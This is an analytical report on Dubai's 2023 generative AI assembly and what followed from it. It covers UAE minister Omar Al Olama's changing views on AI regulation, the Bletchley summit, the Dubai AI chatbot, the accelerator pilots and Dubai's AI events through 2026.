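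In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic based its decision on the model's abilities. If rules had covered only uses, a regulator would have had little to act on until someone misused the model.

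Al Olama's best reply is that even when the danger lay in the model, Anthropic's remedy was a rule separating acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. Breaking into computers was already a crime, and the company gave only defenders access to the model. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

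This reply is strong, but it doesn't show that governments should leave the technology alone. Someone had to test the model before release to know that it needed restrictions, and only the developer could apply them. That developer chose to act in April, but another might not. Criminal law comes too late for the victims and often can't reach an attacker abroad. It is therefore sensible for governments to set rules for most uses and place a few duties on the developers of the most capable models.

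At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July 2026, less than a month before the EU's new powers took effect, Al Olama instead called for a shift from regulation to "governance of impact and outcomes". He also wanted governments to focus less on individual AI models, according to Aletihad's *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates in UN* (2026).

### Loss of control and the UK summit

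On a panel titled "GenAI and Existential Questions for Government", Suwaidan, Christian Gleich of the European Blockchain Association and Faisal Hamady of Boston Consulting Group discussed privacy, liability for intellectual property, and the danger that too much regulation would hold back innovation. The word "existential" apparently referred to the purpose of government, although in discussions of AI it usually refers to the survival of humanity.

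None of the session summaries discusses the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI. The summary of a keynote by Martin Heinig of SAP comes closest, mentioning "concerns about control and ethics" without explaining what kind of control he meant. Wolfart said that the "fear of AI taking over is not justified", but the fuller wording in the Dubai Future Foundation's outcomes document shows that he was talking about creative work. Speakers may have said more than the summaries record.

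AI risk was a familiar subject at the time. On 16 October, four days after the Assembly closed, the UK government published the programme for its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) at Bletchley Park. The first day had separate roundtables on misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability, loss of control, and effects on society. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* explains that the organisers had limited the summit to the most advanced foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The Dubai Assembly had organised its discussion around uses of AI rather than models.

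The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries by roundtable chairs, includes the conclusions of a roundtable on loss of control chaired by Singapore's communications minister. The members thought people could control current systems fairly easily and that those systems posed no existential risk. They also found too little evidence to rule out such a risk from future models, and they suggested that a pause in some kinds of development might be suitable. Another roundtable noted that nobody can withdraw an open model after release, even if it turns out to have dangerous abilities. This point bears on Miller's case for open models and on the UAE's own Falcon.

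Al Olama spoke at Bletchley Park on 1 November, as a photograph published by the Atlantic Council shows. The Technology Innovation Institute was on the UK government's list of attendees. *Bletchley Declaration targets 'harms' in a new age of AI* (Duncan, 2023) reported that the UAE was one of 28 countries that endorsed the summit's declaration. A few days before the summit, the UN had named Al Olama to its new advisory body on AI, according to The National (2023).

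*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is hard to reconcile with what he had told the Assembly. The governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models, mentioned problems of control, and gave the models' developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. All of these points are about the technology. But endorsing the declaration committed the UAE to little, because each country can classify risks according to its own circumstances. In *AI global governance regime gradually taking shape*, Soliman (2023) noted that the declaration also lacks specific policy goals.

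Two of the country's developers, the Technology Innovation Institute and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42, went further in May 2024, when they joined 14 others in promising to state which risks they would find intolerable. They also promised "not [to] develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't reduce those risks, according to *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (Stickings, 2024). The pledge was voluntary, but it applied to models regardless of their use.

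### From catastrophe to acceleration

Al Olama's emphasis changed with his audience. At a business conference in Abu Dhabi in late November 2023, he warned against overregulation, citing the Ottoman Empire's ban on the printing press. By his account, calligraphers feared for their jobs, religious scholars feared fake versions of the Quran, and the sultan's advisers wanted to see what happened to other societies first. He said the ban lasted 200 years (Hetzner, 2023, *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*).

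Two months later he sounded much more worried. In his TIME essay *I Was the First AI Minister in History* (2024), he imagined "rogue AI" paralysing critical infrastructure and cyber-attacks killing large numbers of people. These scenarios are closer to loss of control than anything in the summary of his Dubai talk. He criticised AI laws that take years to come into effect and proposed a short set of "universal basic laws for AI" modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Under these laws, for example, an AI that had to choose which of two critically ill patients to treat would leave the decision to a person. Countries would then base more specific legislation on them. This position is better than the one he took at the Assembly because it allows for some rules that apply to all AI, but he didn't explain how to make models obey them.

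That same month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that countries couldn't regulate AI in isolation and that officials had to understand it first, according to GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister*. In October 2024 he again called for urgency. He said social media was already a problem in 2007 or 2008, and governments were only now discussing solutions. He didn't want them to wait for AI "to get out of hand", as Alomar (2024) reported in *AI will 'get out of hand' without boundaries, UAE minister warns*.

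By April 2025, he was describing the UAE's approach differently. Dubai AI Week's *Outcomes of the Week* (2025) quotes him as saying that every conversation about AI was about innovation and regulation, but that the UAE had adopted a third idea, "acceleration", as its "ethos" for pushing the technology forward. Dubai also announced an AI policy for its government departments that month.

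## What was announced, and what came of it?

Officials launched an alliance of technology companies and a city-information chatbot at the Assembly. The chatbot, Dubai AI, still exists, although Digital Dubai doesn't appear to have published how many people use it or how often its answers are right. The alliance seems to have left no public record after its launch. Dubai did much more with AI in government over the next three years, but most of that work began before the Assembly or came out of later events.

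### The Dubai Generative AI Alliance

Khalfan Belhoul announced the Dubai Generative AI Alliance in his opening keynote. The Dubai Future Foundation (DFF) said the Alliance's members would "tackle government challenges" and speed up the adoption of new technology, mainly through pilots in AI, the metaverse and Web3. The previous year's assembly had been about the metaverse and Web3. The Dubai Media Office called the Alliance a "global alliance to spearhead AI governance" at the top of its closing statement, but the text below mentions only adoption.

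An alliance that runs pilots needs companies with products and departments willing to try them. Leading on governance is a different job that requires regulators and a way of agreeing on rules, and companies that sell AI would have a stake in those rules.

On the day he launched the Alliance, Belhoul spoke as if it were still an idea. "The idea is to come up with some kind of an alliance," he said, according to Cabral. He wanted it to produce "tangible results" and invited companies to join. The launch statements list no members, and there appears to be no public record in English or Arabic of any members, meetings or results since.

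The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DCAI) did not include the Alliance among the projects in its one-year impact report. Its page on the Assembly lists one launch, the chatbot. This is weak evidence that the Alliance did nothing, since it belonged to DFF and could have met in private. But DFF is one of DCAI's founders, and the report includes even a prompt-writing contest.

Technology companies did keep working with DFF, under separate agreements. In 2025 IBM agreed to mentor start-ups, hold workshops and publish joint white papers with the foundation, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Future Foundation, IBM join forces to make Dubai global AI hub*. Google Cloud agreed to train the government's AI officers. DCAI was already matching companies with departments for pilots when Belhoul announced an alliance to do much the same, so the alliance may have had little left to do.

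### Dubai AI

From the first day, residents, visitors and business owners could put questions to Dubai AI on the city's website, dubai.ae, and in the DubaiNow app, much as they would with ChatGPT. It covered 15 sectors, including tourism, aviation, healthcare, entertainment and education, according to Cabral's *Dubai launches ChatGPT-style 'digital city concierge' offering services and information*. Digital Dubai built it with DCAI, and other government departments supplied the information, according to Ahmed's *‘Dubai. AI’ launched as Artificial Intelligence-powered digital city concierge*.

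Official data helps with accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. A language model can garble a correct record or invent something to fill a gap, and a department can forget to update a fee. The regulators' panel had used the examples of cinema and medical chatbots to argue that some errors matter far more than others, and Dubai AI took questions about both restaurants and health. The launch coverage includes no test results.

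DCAI's account of the chatbot's origins conflicts with its own dates. Its impact report traces Dubai AI to "the 72 use cases piloted" in its accelerator, but dates the launch of those pilots to November 2023, a month after the chatbot went live. An eight-week programme that opened in September couldn't have finished by 11 October in any case. The chatbot may have grown out of early work in the accelerator, but probably not out of all 72 projects, which also included translation and tools for finance departments. Or DCAI may have credited its accelerator with something Digital Dubai had mostly built already.

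The dates could also be wrong. The report's timeline puts the first AI Majlis, a forum for government officials, in March 2023, three months before DCAI existed, while the page on the forum gives March 2024.

Dubai Government's *About DubaiAI*, a web page still up in July 2026, describes the chatbot as available around the clock on the website and in the app. In 2023 Digital Dubai planned to put it on every government website and app in the city. The page mentions only the original website and app, although its text may be old.

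Digital Dubai had also promoted the chatbot as a "unified, seamless channel" to the city, but three years after the launch the single channel was still a plan. In November 2026, Digital Dubai's Younus Al Nasser gave the example of a woman new to the city who needs things like a visa and a bank account. He said that she currently has to go to every provider in turn, but that in future the city will respond to a single request, according to *Dubai asks what happens the day after AI becomes normal* (Pereira, 2026). Al Nasser wasn't saying that Dubai AI had failed, since explaining how to get a visa is much easier than issuing one.

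### The accelerator was already running

The accelerator is the part of Dubai's programme most easily mistaken for a result of the Assembly. It attracted 615 start-ups from 55 countries, and about one in twenty won a place, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Centre for AI's Accelerator Programs attract 615 startups from 55 countries*. One track was for government services and the other for media and communications. The Dubai Centre for AI's final figures are 28 companies, 30 government entities, 104 proposed uses and 72 approved pilots.

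By those figures, DCAI comfortably met two of the targets it announced in June 2023, for "dozens" of pilots and more than 20 start-ups. It is less clear whether DCAI trained 1,000 employees. The impact report counts 202 members of departmental AI teams and 31 AI leads, but training sessions could have reached many more people.

The Assembly took place in the middle of all this. It let departments see what companies were selling, and may well have helped individual pilots. But departments had joined the accelerator before the event opened at the Museum of the Future, and DCAI would almost certainly have had its pilots without it.

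### The blueprint and the retreat of 2024

DFF had wanted an assembly every year, but there appears to be no record of one in 2024. DCAI's timeline, which runs to August 2024, does not list one. The main AI developments that year were instead a new plan and a new kind of meeting.

Sheikh Hamdan launched the plan, the Dubai Universal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence, on 29 April 2024. It is a yearly programme for spreading AI across the economy and government, and supports an existing economic agenda that aims for AED100 billion (about $27 billion) a year from digital projects. By June, 22 government entities had chief AI officers, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed announces that AI Retreat will become annual fixture* (2024). DCAI wrote that "each government entity" had one, although it also counted 33 entities among its partners. The chief AI officers seem to be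 a more senior version of the AI leads that departments had appointed in August 2023, before the Assembly.

The first AI Retreat drew more than 2,500 people to the Museum of the Future on 11 June 2024. It was about the same size as the Assembly and in the same building, but decision-makers were more directly involved. Sheikh Hamdan met the heads of Dubai's departments there and told them to speed up work on the ideas under discussion. Four roundtables covered funding, computing, data rules and talent. OpenAI, which had nobody among the Assembly's main speakers, sent its Middle East policy lead to a panel on regulation.

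### AI Week and the policy for government

The Assembly returned in April 2025 as the Dubai Assembly for AI, one of about ten events in the first Dubai AI Week. DFF had expected 2,500 leaders and 25 sessions, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai AI Week to welcome industry leaders, experts and officials*. The final count of more than 10,000 included visitors as well as participants, so it isn't comparable with the forecast or the 2023 attendance. Twenty universities and research institutions took part, whereas the main sessions in 2023 included no university academics.

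The retreat, by contrast, became an invitation-only meeting of about 150 people, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed directs Dubai AI Week to return in April 2026* (2025). So within two years of the original Assembly, DFF had split its work between a large public showcase, which kept the name, and a small meeting for people with authority.

The week's most important product was an AI policy for Dubai's government entities. Their AI should be explainable, able to work with other systems, centred on people and subject to "proactive governance", according to a press release carried by Zawya, a business news site. The release traces the policy to promises officials made at "the AI Retreat at Dubai AI Week 2024". No AI Week took place in 2024, so this must mean the June retreat. Officials credited the retreat, not the Assembly, with the policy.

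The policy fits the approach that Omar Al Olama recommended in 2023, since it governs how departments use AI, not the companies that develop models. The explainability requirement will be hard to meet for any service that runs on a large language model, including Dubai AI. The release mentions no penalties and doesn't explain who will check that departments comply.

Digital Dubai and DFF published the first *Dubai State of AI Report* at the same time. They estimated that AI could add a cumulative AED235 billion (about $64 billion) to the economy by 2030. The figure comes from "internal estimates and proportional economic modelling", a description too vague for outsiders to check the figure.

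Mohammad Al Gergawi, DFF's managing director, said the week built on years of earlier "events, forums, and global gatherings". The Assembly was presumably one of these, but officials gave it little more credit than that.

### What happened in 2026

Sheikh Hamdan ordered a second AI Week for April 2026, with twice as many events. In February, officials were still promising to hold it from 6 to 9 April, with another Dubai Assembly for AI on the programme, according to Dubai Media Office's *Second edition of Dubai AI Week 2026 to take place*.

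Dubai AI Week 2026 almost certainly didn't happen as scheduled. By March, organisers had postponed several events in the region because of Iranian attacks, according to The National's *Art Dubai 2026 shifts to May with more focused and flexible format* (2026). Albarakati's *Dubai crams events delayed by the war into autumn* (2026) reported that the war pushed much of Dubai's spring calendar into the last four months of the year. Neither article mentions AI Week, but parts of it were held later. Middle East AI News' *Dubai AI Festival to take place during Dubai AI Week 2026* had listed the festival, a trade show for investors and start-ups, for 7 and 8 April. It opened on 26 October instead, according to Xinhua's *Dubai AI Festival 2026 underway in UAE* (2026). Sheikh Hamdan used the occasion to set a target of more than 1,000 specialist AI companies in Dubai by 2030, Al Bayan's *حمدان بن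 محمد* (2026) reported.

The AI Retreat moved to 18 November, the first day of Dubai Future Week, a broader event that DFF organised at Emirates Towers and the Museum of the Future. There appears to be no record of a Dubai Assembly for AI in 2026.

Belhoul had offered predictions in 2023, but he opened the retreat with questions. He asked what happens "the day after AI becomes the norm", who the customer is once AI agents trade with one another, and whom people can trust once anything can be generated. He also warned that AI would start to build and improve itself, a subject absent from DFF's 2023 session summaries. According to Pereira, officials went home with a "homework list" of such questions and were supposed to bring answers to the next Dubai Future Week. Al Bayan's *حمدان بن محمد يوجه بتنظيم الدورة القادمة لأسبوع دبي للمستقبل 2027* (2026) reported that Sheikh Hamdan has since ordered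 that event to be held in 2027.

### Did the pilots become services?

Officials have published several totals for AI projects in Dubai's government, and they count different things.

| Date | Total | What officials counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2023 | 72 | Approved pilots in the first accelerator |
| April 2025 | 75 | AI projects that Dubai had piloted |
| April 2025 | More than 100 | Uses of AI "either already deployed or in development" |
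| December 2025 | 105 | Uses that departments proposed for the second accelerator |

None of these figures is a count of services in daily use. Even the first is ambiguous, because DCAI describes the same 72 pilots as approved in one place, launched in another and executed in a third. The total of 75 comes from a DCAI report on AI in government. If it includes the original 72, departments had added only three pilots in well over a year, which seems too few for a government trying to move so quickly, so DCAI may have changed how it counts.

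The third total combines finished and unfinished work. The press release for the *State of AI Report* says many of the uses are operational and have "measurable outcomes", but it gives no measurements.

DCAI had planned its second accelerator for the end of 2024 but finished it a year late. Companies and departments tested assistants for call-centre staff, a tool for sending ambulances where people need them, a symptom checker for patients and a system for restoring archaeological objects, according to Dubai Media Office's *DCAI showcases new wave of AI solutions transforming government services*. These projects are more specific than anything in the account of the first round, but they were still tests, and the statement doesn't mention which projects from 2023 had continued.

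Two other pieces of evidence are weaker than they sound. In a survey that the government's human resources department published in April 2025, 97% of Dubai government employees said generative AI had a positive effect on government operations, but this measures enthusiasm rather than results. According to Dubai AI Week's summary of the week, Emirates, whose chief operating officer had spoken at the Assembly, saved 8,849 hours of recruiters' time by using AI to shortlist 3.2 million job applications, or about ten seconds per application. But the airline is not a government department, and nothing connects its software to DCAI's pilots.

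Departments also have a reason to play up their AI work. Sheikh Hamdan announced in April 2025 that the government would evaluate every entity on how it builds AI into its operations. Unless the evaluators also look at results, an entity can improve its standing by adding AI to a service, whether or not the service gets better.

The crown prince had asked officials in June 2024 to move from exploring AI to using it. More than two years later, the retreat held a panel on the same problem, called "Beyond the pilot phase". The heads of Dubai's education regulator and health authority discussed how to turn pilots into everyday operations and which solutions had proved effective, according to Al Bayan's *خلوة الذكاء الاصطناعي تستعرض منجزات دبي والتوجهات المقبلة* (2026). The newspaper, which belongs to the government's media group, doesn't name any of those solutions or give figures for them.

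Some of the 72 pilots have probably become working services, since it would be odd for all of them to fail while departments were appointing AI officers and running a second round. No one outside the government knows how many did or whether they work well. DCAI says it keeps the region's largest repository of government uses of AI, so it could presumably publish what happened to each pilot, but it doesn't appear to have done so.
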